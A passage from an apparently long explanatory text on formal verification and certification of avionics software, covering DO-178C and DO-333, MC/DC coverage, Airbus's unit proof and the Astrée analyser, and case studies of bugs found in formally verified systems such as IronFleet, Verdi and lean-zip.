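| High-level requirement | The software enables the reversers when the pilot has pulled the lever and the left or right landing gear carries weight. |
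| Low-level requirement | The function returns A and (B or C), where A stands for the lever, B for the left gear and C for the right gear. |
| Source code | One line of C that calculates this |
| Executable code | The processor instructions that the compiler produces from it |

Reviewers compare each tier with the one above and check that it is consistent, testable, and compatible with the aircraft's computer. Testers then run the executable code on cases derived from the requirements, including some with abnormal inputs.

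Traceability means that records link every item to the items above and below it. Developers can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody has implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for. Some requirements don't come from a higher-level one. For instance, a designer might decide that a gear sensor must show weight for a tenth of a second before the software accepts the reading. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developer has to report it to the safety engineers because the delay could matter on a short runway.

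With this arrangement, someone understands each step without anyone having to understand them all. The engineer who knows why an open thrust reverser is deadly in flight doesn't have to read C, and the person who reviews the C needs to know the low-level requirement and the coding rules but no aerodynamics.

CompCert's proofs divide the work in a similar way, and they combine into one theorem because neighbouring passes share an exact definition of the language between them. Two reviewers in an aviation project usually share a document in English instead. If whoever wrote the high-level requirement meant "at least one gear" and the programmer reads "one gear or the other, but not both", each reviewer may approve a step that makes sense to them even though the code does not do what the requirement was meant to say.

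The authority reads very little of this material. A developer normally submits a plan, an index of the software's parts and a summary of what was achieved, and must provide anything else on request. Auditors visit at a few stages, pick some requirements and follow their links to the code and test results. At Darlington, by contrast, the regulator's consultant redid many of the proofs himself. If one link in a thousand were wrong, an auditor who checked a hundred at random would find no errors nine times out of ten. An audit can therefore expose a careless organisation, but it will probably miss an isolated mistake.

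Verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development, according to Moy and Ledinot (2013) in *Testing or Formal Verification*. They also report that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. That is an impressive record, though it excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented wrong requirements.

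### Four tests for a level A decision

Testers use structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code their tests have exercised, to judge whether they have tested enough. They write the tests from the requirements, and a tool then reports which parts of the code the tests missed. A gap can mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For A and (B or C), four tests are enough:

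| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on left gear | C: weight on right gear | Reversers enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, which shows that A affects it. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

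Testing four combinations instead of eight can miss an error. Suppose the programmer read "or" as "one but not both". The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests satisfy the level A criterion for its code as well. Yet it would refuse to enable the reversers after a normal landing, with weight on both gears. A sensible tester would try that case because the requirement plainly covers it, but the coverage criterion can be met without it. A proof that the code matches the low-level requirement has to cover all eight combinations of A, B and C, so it would fail where all three are true.

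### What DO-333 allows

Under DO-178B, a developer who wanted to use a proof instead of tests had to present it as an "alternative method" and persuade the authority from scratch. Airbus did this for the A380, though Joyce notes that it was apparently not easy. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee began revising the standard in 2005 and assigned one subgroup to write rules for proofs. The result is DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C.

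DO-333 covers three kinds of method. Deductive proof derives properties by logical rules, as in the seL4 project. Model checking explores every state that a model can reach. Abstract interpretation calculates with approximations, such as ranges of values, that include everything the program could do. Two accounts of what these methods may replace are Brown, Delseny and colleagues' *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by members of the group that drafted the supplement, and AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, by a company that sells proof tools:

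| Conventional evidence | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Review of whether one tier complies with the tier above | Yes, if both are in a formal notation |
| Review of whether requirements contradict each other | Yes |
| Review of whether a formal requirement matches the English one | No |
| Review of whether a derived requirement is justified | No |
| Tests of the code against its requirements | Yes, if the result carries over to the executable code |
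| Tests that software and hardware work together | No |

A developer may use as much or as little proof as they like, but any method must meet three conditions. Its notation must have a mathematically defined meaning. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.

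The formal model must also be a "conservative representation", meaning that whatever is true of the model is true of the system it represents. Joyce illustrates this with a controller that switches power on and off in response to three signals. Suppose x and y both switch it on, z switches it off, and an engineer wants to simplify the model by leaving out y. If the engineer just deletes y, they can prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false of the real controller because y can switch it on. A conservative model would let the power come on at any moment after z, so the engineer could prove less from it, but everything they proved would be true of the controller.

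Joyce, who belonged to the subgroup, lists several worries about the text, including that it doesn't settle what evidence should convince an authority that a method is sound or a model conservative. He attributes this to the committee's wish to favour no particular technology. As a result, a developer with an unfamiliar proof tool still has to persuade the authority to accept it.

### What takes the place of coverage

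Statement coverage is meaningless for a proof, because a proof covers every possible run of the program. But testers also use coverage to find missing requirements and unwanted code, and a proof can succeed despite either problem. DO-333 therefore replaces coverage measurement with four other checks.

The developer has to show that the proof covers each requirement completely, which mostly means checking its assumptions.

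The set of requirements must also be complete. Suppose the low-level requirement specified only that the function returns "true" when the lever is pulled and a gear carries weight. A function that always returns "true" would satisfy it and enable the reversers at cruising altitude. To prevent this, the requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. A tool can check that the listed cases leave no gaps, but it can't detect that a whole function, such as a warning light, was left out. If the developer can't demonstrate completeness, Brown and colleagues say, structural coverage analysis is required again.

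Data must flow only as intended. A function might return the right answer but also overwrite a value that the brakes use, and a proof about the answer alone would not reveal the overwrite. Tools can compare the inputs and outputs in the code with those in the design.

Finally, someone has to look for dead code, which no input can reach. It can't affect a proof about what the program does, but a later change might make it reachable. DO-333 assigns this search to review or some other non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical tool can find every piece of dead code, so a tool advertised as doing so would be unsound.

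The subgroup concluded that it was practical to establish coverage for a software component by either proof or testing, but not by a mixture of the two. Joyce points out that a developer who proves most of a component and tests the rest could end up doing almost as much testing as before.

### From source code to the aircraft's computer

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs executable code. DO-333 adds an objective called property preservation, which requires the developer to show that what was proved about the source code still holds after compilation.

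One way is to keep the translation simple enough to follow. The programmers avoid awkward language features, the compiler runs with settings that preserve the program's structure, and engineers examine any machine code that has no counterpart in the source. AdaCore suggests running the integration tests twice, once with the proved properties compiled into the program as run-time checks and once without. Matching results are some evidence that the compiler has preserved the properties. Testing can't provide the assurance of CompCert's theorem, but it does use the actual compiler and processor.

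Tests on the target computer remain compulsory even with a verified compiler. A theorem about C code does not cover a miswired sensor, an interrupt that arrives too late or a memory chip that differs from its data sheet. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2010 that testing would remain the primary means of verifying executable code. AdaCore's later guide, however, treats tests of software and hardware together as the only ones that proof cannot replace. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because high-level requirements must be in a formal notation before code can be proved against them, and most projects still write them in English.

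### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving proof tools from research into its software teams in 2001. Its main technique, unit proof, replaces unit testing, in which engineers test each C function separately against its low-level requirements. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, including Hervé Delseny of Airbus, describe the use of unit proof on parts of the critical software of the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350.

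During design, an engineer writes a contract for each function. The contract states what the function may assume about its inputs (the precondition), what must be true of its outputs (the postcondition), and which data it may read and change. For the thrust reversers, the postcondition would be that the result equals A and (B or C). Once the C code is written, a proof tool called Caveat extracts the actual data flow for comparison with the design, then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. An engineer examines whatever the tool fails to prove.

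High-level requirements stayed in English, so Airbus still tested how functions worked together. It also analysed the compiler's output and searched by hand for unreachable code. Moy and Ledinot report that even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, because the tool can repeat a proof automatically when a function changes, whereas people often have to rewrite the tests. They give no figure for the saving.

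In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe Airbus's progress by 2018. Airbus was replacing Caveat, which had become obsolete, with the WP component of Frama-C, an open platform for analysing C. Verification had reached about 70 per cent of development costs, and Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Engineers now wrote the contracts in a special language, and a compiler used them to generate the input for either proofs or tests.

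Unit proof could verify about 90 per cent of the code, and about 90 per cent of those proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. The team was confident of halving the cost on its first two projects but had no firm measurements, and it admitted missing the 75 per cent target. These are an aircraft maker's estimates of its own method, so the automation figures deserve more trust than the forecast of savings.

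Even with the proofs, assembly code and unusual C still needed tests, and people still had to review some of the preconditions. To manage the mix of proof and testing, a configuration file recorded whether Airbus had proved each function or tested it to the usual coverage standard.

To make proofs easier, Airbus also ran Frama-C on the assumption that arithmetic never overflows, the same assumption that misled Bentley about binary search. To justify it, Airbus relied on another tool, Astrée, which can show that a program has no run-time errors of this sort. The proofs also treated fractional numbers as exact, and an analyser called Fluctuat showed that rounding errors were small enough for this to be safe. Each proof therefore depended on results from other tools, and the developer had to make sure that no assumption went unchecked.

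Brahmi and colleagues also planned to compile level A software with CompCert, which would make the usual comparison of source and machine code unnecessary. They named the ATR Multi-Function Computer as one of the next two large projects, and AbsInt announced CompCert's qualification for it in 2026.

### Dassault's flight controls and NASA's case studies

From 2004, the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation experimented with proof for a different purpose. It wanted to show that abnormal inputs could never break the assumptions inside the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets, for example that the argument of a library function stays within its permitted range. There were a few hundred such assumptions. A program generates the software as C code from engineers' diagrams, in units of about 50,000 lines.

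Designing tests to break the assumptions was expensive and inconclusive, so Dassault's engineers had been justifying each assumption by hand. With Frama-C, abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of the assumptions, and deductive proof dealt with the rest. An expert took about a month to set this up. The manual analysis took about as long, but the engineers had to repeat it for every release, whereas most of the Frama-C analysis could be rerun automatically. Dassault therefore saved no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, until a large change to the algorithms required the expert again. Because the comparison is with manual analysis, it is little evidence of how proof compares with testing.

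Engineers at the American company Rockwell Collins translated the English requirements for a cockpit display manager into 563 formal properties and ran a model checker on the design, which consisted of more than 16,000 graphical blocks. One of the five subsystems had 1.5 × 10^37 possible states. The checker found 98 errors. Independent reviewers compared each formal property with the original English requirement. Cofer used the project to show which DO-178C objectives such evidence could meet, although the company had tested the generated code conventionally.

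In 2012, NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to give developers and authorities a fuller example to follow. In *DO-333 Certification Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller (2014) applied all three kinds of method to a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's state with the state the pilot has requested and calculates steering commands. The system has two channels, one for each pilot's side.

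They used theorem proving to check how the two channels stay synchronized, model checking for the logic that switches a channel between modes, and abstract interpretation for the source code of the control laws. Each method suits its task. Two channels that exchange messages can interleave their steps in very many ways, which a general argument may handle better than a search. Mode logic has many states but mostly yes-or-no variables, so a computer can search it. Control laws involve a lot of arithmetic, where the danger is an overflow or a division by zero.

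For each method, the study sets out evidence that an applicant could offer for particular objectives. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* page states that the material does not represent a complete certification effort. The study shows what a good application might look like, but because no authority had to accept the material, it does not show whether such an application would succeed.

### Qualifying the tools

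If a proof replaces a test, the proof tool has become part of the evidence. The rules for qualifying such tools are in a separate standard, DO-330. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. How demanding the process is depends on the software's level and on the harm that the tool could do. DO-178C distinguishes five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

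| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to drop some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, in the activity it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator belongs in the top row. A proof tool can miss a fault in the aircraft's program but can't introduce one. If it only replaces the checks it automates, TQL-5 is enough. If the developer also relies on its results to leave out, say, run-time protection against overflow, the tool needs TQL-4 on a level A or B project.

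Compilers belong in the top row too, but developers seldom qualify them, so CompCert's qualification in 2026 was unusual. Developers usually test the compiled program instead, which counts as checking the compiler's output. The same rule applies to tools that produce certificates. If a small qualified checker examines every answer from a large solver, the solver itself needs no qualification.

Qualifying a tool under DO-330 requires written requirements, tests and records, but not a proof that the tool is correct. This is much like what DO-178C requires for the aircraft's own software, with less required at the lower levels. Qualification applies only to one project and one use, so, as AdaCore points out, an off-the-shelf tool is at best "qualifiable". Airbus had to automate the qualification tests because the number of combinations of options, processors and operating systems became unmanageable.

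### What the authorities accept in 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-333 in its circular on airborne software, *AC 20-115D* (2017), which is still in force. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in its *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both describe DO-178C as an acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, but not the only one. A developer who chooses it must meet every objective for the software's level. Companies with a good record under DO-178B may keep their old procedures for new software. If these include formal methods, the authority must have accepted them on an earlier certified project.

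A proof therefore counts as normal evidence in both the United States and Europe. For levels A and B, however, EASA's guidance recommends considering protection against errors while the program runs, because relying on static analysis alone may not be appropriate. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues worried that belief in proofs would lead designers to leave out such protection.

The rules for proofs, set out in DO-333, look stable. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records requests to change the supplement on model-based development, the volume of supporting information, and DO-330, but none to change DO-333. The main addition under way is DO-395, a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software. The FAA (2026) lists a new accompanying circular, AC 20-115E, in its June status report. At the RTCA meeting, a committee member from the avionics maker Garmin asked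 whether off-the-shelf software could reach a high level of criticality. The FAA's representative wanted to see the finished document, and how industry used it, before deciding about levels A and B.

That decision could matter for publicly available verified software such as seL4. Its proof is stronger evidence that the code matches its specification than most level A projects can provide. But under DO-178C, a developer who wanted to fly seL4 at level A would also have to supply plans, reviewed requirements, traceability from the aircraft's needs to the code, and tests on the target computer.

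## How can an analyser cover an entire flight-control program?

Airbus's unit proofs deal with one C function at a time and assume that arithmetic never overflows. Nobody can check that assumption function by function, because a number's size depends on what the rest of the program did to it earlier. Airbus therefore uses Astrée, which analyses a program's complete source code. Patrick and Radhia Cousot and their colleagues began writing Astrée in Paris in November 2001.

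Engineers don't have to give Astrée a specification, because it looks for run-time errors, which are operations that no correct program should carry out, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. Even for these errors, results by Church, Gödel and Turing in the 1930s imply that no analyser can finish on every program and always give the right answer. Astrée is sound, so it never misses an error of the kinds it looks for, but it sometimes warns of an error that cannot happen, which is called a false alarm.

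### One pass for every possible run

The analyser uses abstract interpretation, which the Cousots introduced in the 1970s. It goes through the program much as a computer would, but replaces each exact value with a set that contains every value the variable could have at that point. The simplest sets are intervals. If a speed is between 0 and 600 and a correction is between −5 and 5, their sum is between −5 and 605, so two additions cover every combination. Where two branches of the program meet again, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both results. For example, [1, 2] and [5, 6] become [1, 6]. This interval includes values that never occur, which may cause a false alarm but cannot make the analyser miss an error.

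Loops are harder. Suppose x starts at 0, and the program adds 1 as long as x is less than 1,000. The analyser needs an interval X that contains every value x can have when the program reaches the test. It must satisfy

X = [0, 0] ∪ ((X ∩ (−∞, 999]) + [1, 1]),

where ∪ stands for the smallest interval containing both parts. The first part is the starting value. The second takes the values that pass the test and adds 1 to them. The obvious way to solve this is to begin with nothing and keep recalculating the right side until it stops changing, which takes about a thousand rounds. A flight-control program repeats its main loop every 10 milliseconds for up to ten hours, or 3.6 million times.

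In *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues explain two shortcuts that avoid this. Widening compares two successive rounds and, if a bound has moved, makes it infinite. Narrowing then recalculates and replaces infinite bounds with finite ones where it can.

| Round | Plain recalculation | With widening and narrowing |
|---|---|---|
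| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, +∞), by widening |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 1000], by narrowing |
| 4 | [0, 3] | [0, 1000], no change |
| 1,001 | [0, 1000] | |
| 1,002 | [0, 1000], no change | |

Widening produces a guess, which the last round checks. The interval [0, 1000] contains the starting value, and each pass through the loop takes any value in the interval to another value in it, so x always stays within it. This makes the interval an invariant like those in the seL4 proof, except that a program found it. The loop ends only when x is at least 1,000, so x is then exactly 1,000. The right-hand column would have the same number of rounds for a loop that counts to ten million.

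Some loops have no test that narrowing can use. Suppose x starts at 5 and every cycle replaces it with 0.9x + 35. If widening jumps to infinity, the recalculated bound is infinite too. Astrée therefore widens in stages, through a list of thresholds. If the thresholds are powers of ten, the first cycle gives 39.5, so the bound moves up to 100. From 100 the next value could be 125, so the bound moves to 1,000. From 1,000 the next value is at most 935, so the bound of 1,000 holds for every later cycle. The true limit is 350, but 1,000 is low enough to rule out an overflow.

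### Relations between variables

Intervals describe each variable separately, which causes false alarms even in very short programs:

1. x ← an input between 0 and 10
2. y ← x + 1
3. z ← 100 / (y − x)

The analyser records that x is in [0, 10] and y in [1, 11]. From these intervals alone, y − x could be anything from −9 to 11. Zero is in that range, so the analyser warns of a division by zero, although y − x is always 1.

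The octagon domain removes this alarm. An abstract domain is a kind of set that the analyser can calculate with. Octagons limit the sums and differences of two variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. After line 2 the analyser derives y − x ≤ 1 and x − y ≤ −1, so the divisor is exactly 1. On a graph of x against y, intervals give a rectangle, and the octagon's limits cut off its corners.

In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe a false alarm of this kind in an Airbus program that passes messages between systems. The program picks one of 52 entries, each with a starting position and a count, and then reads that many places in a second table. The largest start is 1,117 and the largest count is 342, so an analysis using only intervals allows reads up to position 1,458. Everything after position 1,118 is filler, which would be an invalid value. But the start and count in each entry add up to at most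 1,119, so the program never reads past position 1,118. To make Astrée find this limit, the engineers set it to examine the 52 entries separately before merging the results. The alarm disappeared only after Astrée's developers also improved the exchange of information between intervals and octagons.

Tracking relations among all the variables at once would take too long, because the time for one octagon operation grows with the cube of the number of variables, and a flight-control program has about 10,000. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, instead group variables that appear together in the same small block of code. Their main program needed 2,600 octagons with about four variables each, and only 400 of those improved the result. They could run the full analysis at night and use the list of helpful octagons for faster runs the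 next day.

### Filters, rounding and paths

Blanchet and colleagues looked for what else Astrée needed by testing it on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced groups of alarms to a common cause, improved the analyser and ran it again. One correction often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms.

Many of the alarms came from digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new reading with the filter's own previous outputs. Take a filter that computes

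new output = 1.5X − 0.7Y + t,

where X is the last output, Y is the one before, and the contribution t of the new reading is between −1 and 1. If X and Y are both between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic allows a new output of 23, then one of 42.5, and so on without limit. The real filter is stable, because X and Y cannot keep taking the worst combination of values.

The quantity Q = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² captures this. Without a new reading, one step of the filter multiplies Q by exactly 0.7, as one can check by replacing X with 1.5X − 0.7Y and Y with X. The step therefore multiplies √Q by about 0.837, and a new reading adds at most 1. If √Q starts at or below 6.12, it stays there, since 0.837 × 6.12 + 1 is about 6.12. The points with √Q ≤ 6.12 form an ellipse, on which X never exceeds 13.8. Blanchet and colleagues proved the general rule and added a domain of ellipses to Astrée, which recognises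 such filters in the code and calculates the limits itself.

This calculation uses exact numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds. Adding 1 to 1,125,899,973,951,488 and subtracting 1 from it should give two numbers that differ by 2. When stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, they differ by 134,217,728, as École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* shows. Astrée allows for the worst rounding error in every operation of the program. Its own arithmetic is also rounded, so it always rounds the bounds of an interval outwards.

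The third addition was splitting by execution path. Airbus's code often estimates a value from a table by dividing by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Suppose the table contains 0, 10 and 25. The lower neighbour is 0 or 10, and the upper one is 10 or 25. If the analyser merges the two cases, it records only the ranges [0, 10] and [10, 25], whose difference could be 0, so it raises an alarm for division by zero. Keeping the cases apart gives differences of 10 and 15, which avoids the alarm. Every further split multiplies the number of cases, so Astrée splits only in selected places and merges the cases soon afterwards.

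Generated code also tends to store the result of a test, such as "x is zero", and use it much later to decide whether to divide by x. Following separate paths until then would take too much computation, so Astrée uses small decision trees that record the possible values of x for each stored result. Blanchet and colleagues limited each tree to three yes-or-no variables because groups of up to 36 had made the analysis far too slow.

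### Results on Airbus programs

Precision matters because people have to examine every alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof. Their analyser at first raised 1,200 false alarms on a 132,000-line program, and the new domains cut these to 11. In November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, and raised no alarms.

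Next came the A380's primary flight-control software, which Cousot (2007) puts at a million lines. Airbus began using Astrée on it at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. Bertrane and colleagues report results for two families of Airbus-type control software of up to a million lines, but they do not name the aircraft. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*, by Monniaux, also includes a fly-by-wire program of intermediate size.

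| Software | Lines of C | Running time | False alarms at the end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A340 primary flight control | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 | École Normale Supérieure |
| Airbus control program | about 200,000 | about 6 h | 0, after 467 alarms in the first run | Delmas and Souyris |
| Fly-by-wire program | 380,000 | 10 h 30 min | 0 | Monniaux |
| Two families of avionics programs | 100,000 to 1 million | 2 to 53 h | 0 | Bertrane and colleagues |

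These results come from the analyser's makers and from Airbus, its first customer, and they apply to one kind of program. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) states that Astrée accepts many C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. Developing Astrée and adapting it to the first family of Airbus programs took three years, and adapting it to the second took about another year. To analyse the safety software of a European supply spacecraft, which was only 14,000 lines long, the team had to add a domain for quaternions, groups of four numbers that describe a rotation. Astrée then analysed a C version in under an hour without false alarms, but the version that flew was written in Ada.

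AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. Its distributor now advertises analysis of C++ as well as C, and of data races, in which two tasks use the same data at once without coordination. Programs with several interacting tasks are much harder to analyse precisely. *INS*, a project page of the French research funding agency ANR, reports that after four years a research version called AstréeA could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus program of this kind, but with many alarms.

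### What the engineers read

An analysis without alarms rests on an invariant that hardly anyone reads. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) reports that engineers usually just search the output for "WARN". For the 132,000-line program, Blanchet and colleagues saved the main loop's invariant as a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes. Its roughly 82,000 statements included 25,400 about the clock, 38,300 about sums and differences, and 1,900 about ellipses. The statements contained more than 16,000 different fractional constants, at most 550 of which appear in the program itself.

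When engineers find the source of an alarm, they have to understand that small part of the program very well. Delmas and Souyris recommend working backwards from the alarm, writing the calculated interval beside each arrow on the control engineers' diagram and looking for a sudden jump. In the 200,000-line program, one value was between about −5,000 and 6,700 before one operation and reached 1.4 million after it. A second use of the same operation pushed the range to the largest number the computer can store. The engineers extracted this piece into a small test program, which Astrée could analyse quickly, and sent it to the developers. The developers found that Astrée was widening too often and added an option to widen less frequently. That reduced the alarms from 467 to 327, and splitting the cases in the table calculation reduced them to 11.

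At least one of the 11 was a real error. The program checked that two hardware readings were each at least 25, then divided by their sum. But it read the hardware again for the division, and by then both readings could have fallen to 0. A test would find this only if the readings changed in the instant between the check and the division.

Engineers cannot skip any alarms, because after each one Astrée assumes that the error did not happen. If a program divides by x on two successive lines, and x may be 0, Astrée warns only about the first line. It then continues with only the nonzero values of x, so it raises no alarm for the second line. An engineer who wrongly dismisses the first alarm therefore gets no warning about the second division.

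### What an analysis without alarms establishes

If Astrée raises no alarm, the source code never divides by zero, reads outside an array, follows an invalid pointer or produces a number outside its type's range, on any run that fits the stated assumptions. Users can add other conditions for Astrée to check. But if someone types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the rule that moves the elevator, the aircraft may pitch up when it should pitch down, and Astrée need not raise an alarm as long as the numbers stay within range. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, write that freedom from run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

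Engineers supply the assumptions, including the range of every sensor input, and Astrée uses them without checking them. For their 200,000-line program, Delmas and Souyris also replaced the sine and cosine functions with a statement that the result is between −1 and 1. They set a limit of 3.6 million cycles, since a counter that goes up by one each cycle would otherwise eventually overflow. The proof therefore covers only ten hours of operation.

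Astrée also does not show that each cycle finishes within its 10 milliseconds. Other tools calculate an upper limit on the execution time, and AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* explains that they work on the finished binary because the compiler, the linker and the hardware all affect timing. Reading from memory may take one processor cycle if the data are in the cache and dozens if they are not. AbsInt's tool, aiT, also uses abstract interpretation, with sets of possible cache contents. If the data must be in the cache whichever path the program took, aiT can count the access as fast, and otherwise it has to allow for a slow one. It then looks for the path with the highest total. The limit is reliable only if the model of the processor is accurate. A similar tool calculates the most memory that nested function calls can use.

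### Trusting the analyser

Astrée consists of 80,000 lines of OCaml and 12,000 lines of C, about two thirds the size of the A340 program, and took four or five people about seven years. Mathematical proofs support its methods, but nobody has proved that its code implements those methods correctly. A bug that made an interval too wide would cause a false alarm, which someone would investigate, but one that made it too narrow might cause Astrée to miss a real error, and the output would look like a success. The analyser is therefore in the trusted base, and avionics makers qualify it by testing.

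Finding an invariant takes much more work than checking it. Patrick Cousot suggested using a small proved checker for Astrée's invariants, like those used for solvers' certificates. According to Monniaux, the team did not do this because the checker would have needed its own version of every domain, and would have had to imitate Astrée's in detail to reach the same results. Astrée does recheck each loop invariant after finding it, but with the same code, so a mistake in how it treats multiplication, for example, would affect both the search and the check.

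Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Xavier Leroy and colleagues took the more direct route with Verasco, an analyser for C that they presented in 2015. They proved in Rocq that it never misses a run-time error of the kinds it covers. Verasco works on one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and its proof can be combined with CompCert's. CompCert's theorem applies only to programs that never go wrong, and Verasco's proof guarantees this for any program it analyses without raising an alarm.

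Proving Verasco correct meant giving up speed and precision. Jourdan and colleagues tried it on programs of at most a few hundred lines, and some took minutes to analyse. Astrée had analysed the A340 software at about 1,650 lines a minute on a 2003 PC. Verasco has domains for intervals, octagons and more general relations between variables, but none for digital filters, so it would probably raise many false alarms on flight-control code. Makers of such code therefore have to choose between an analyser with a proof and one that can handle the whole program, which is what Airbus needs.

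## Where have verified and certified systems failed?

Every guarantee described so far covers part of a system and depends on assumptions about the rest. When a verified or certified system fails, the error may be in code that nobody proved correct, in the specification, in the requirements behind it, or in the hardware. More proof would have prevented only some of the failures below.

### Unproved code around a proved core

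A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which must agree on the data even if messages get lost or a machine crashes. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. All three are research prototypes, of 20,000 to 54,000 lines each.

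The researchers read the code and documentation to find where the proved part relied on assumptions about something outside it, then tried to break those assumptions. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and returned false error reports. They also checked whether a bug from one system occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months on this and searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement.

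They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the solver had crashed. |

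Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could crash or hang a server. One of those nine also let clients hide commands inside data, because Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not stop clients from putting those characters in the data. Verdi's proof covered what the servers do with a command, but not how they split their input into commands.

The bug in the build tool arose because IronFleet came with a 64-bit solver and 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed as soon as it started. The verifier then printed one message that reported no errors and another that reported the crash. The build tool read only the first message, so it accepted any program, even one with a false assertion.

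IronFleet's servers filtered out duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. Without the filter, a payment system could have moved money twice if a message arrived twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap in the specification and did not consider it a bug, and they added a comment to the code to clarify it. The researchers generalized their method into a tool that tests specifications by disabling parts of a program at random and reporting any change that still passes verification.

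Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, although one of their classifications is debatable. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that lists the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed the leading server. They classify this as a bug in the connecting code because the proof did not cover memory use, but Rocq had generated the function from proved code.

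Proving more of each system would have prevented many of the 11 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had no bugs of this kind. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, while Verdi failed on messages that were too large.

More recently, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing less than a gigabyte of data gives back the original. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker would send other files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in April 2026 in which the language model Claude attacked the program with random and deliberately damaged files. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification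 would not lead Claude to stop early. After about 19 hours and 106 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the proved code and two flaws outside it.

The first was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed it. The second was in Lean's runtime, which reserved 24 + n bytes to store n bytes. On a 64-bit computer, sums wrap around at 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then copied the file past the end of them. Like the binary search error, this was an integer overflow, and it affected every version of Lean up to that time.

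A theorem about the archive reader would have caught the first flaw only if it included a bound on memory use. Catching the second would have required proving the runtime correct or analysing it, since the runtime is written in C and C++ and lies outside Lean's logic.

### A step missing from the Wi-Fi model

Faults in a specification can survive much longer, because the proof succeeds and gives no reason to look further. In 2005 researchers published proofs, at least in outline, that the handshake of WPA2 was secure. WPA2 is the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks, and the handshake is the exchange in which a phone and a router agree on a key:

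1. The router sends the phone a random number.
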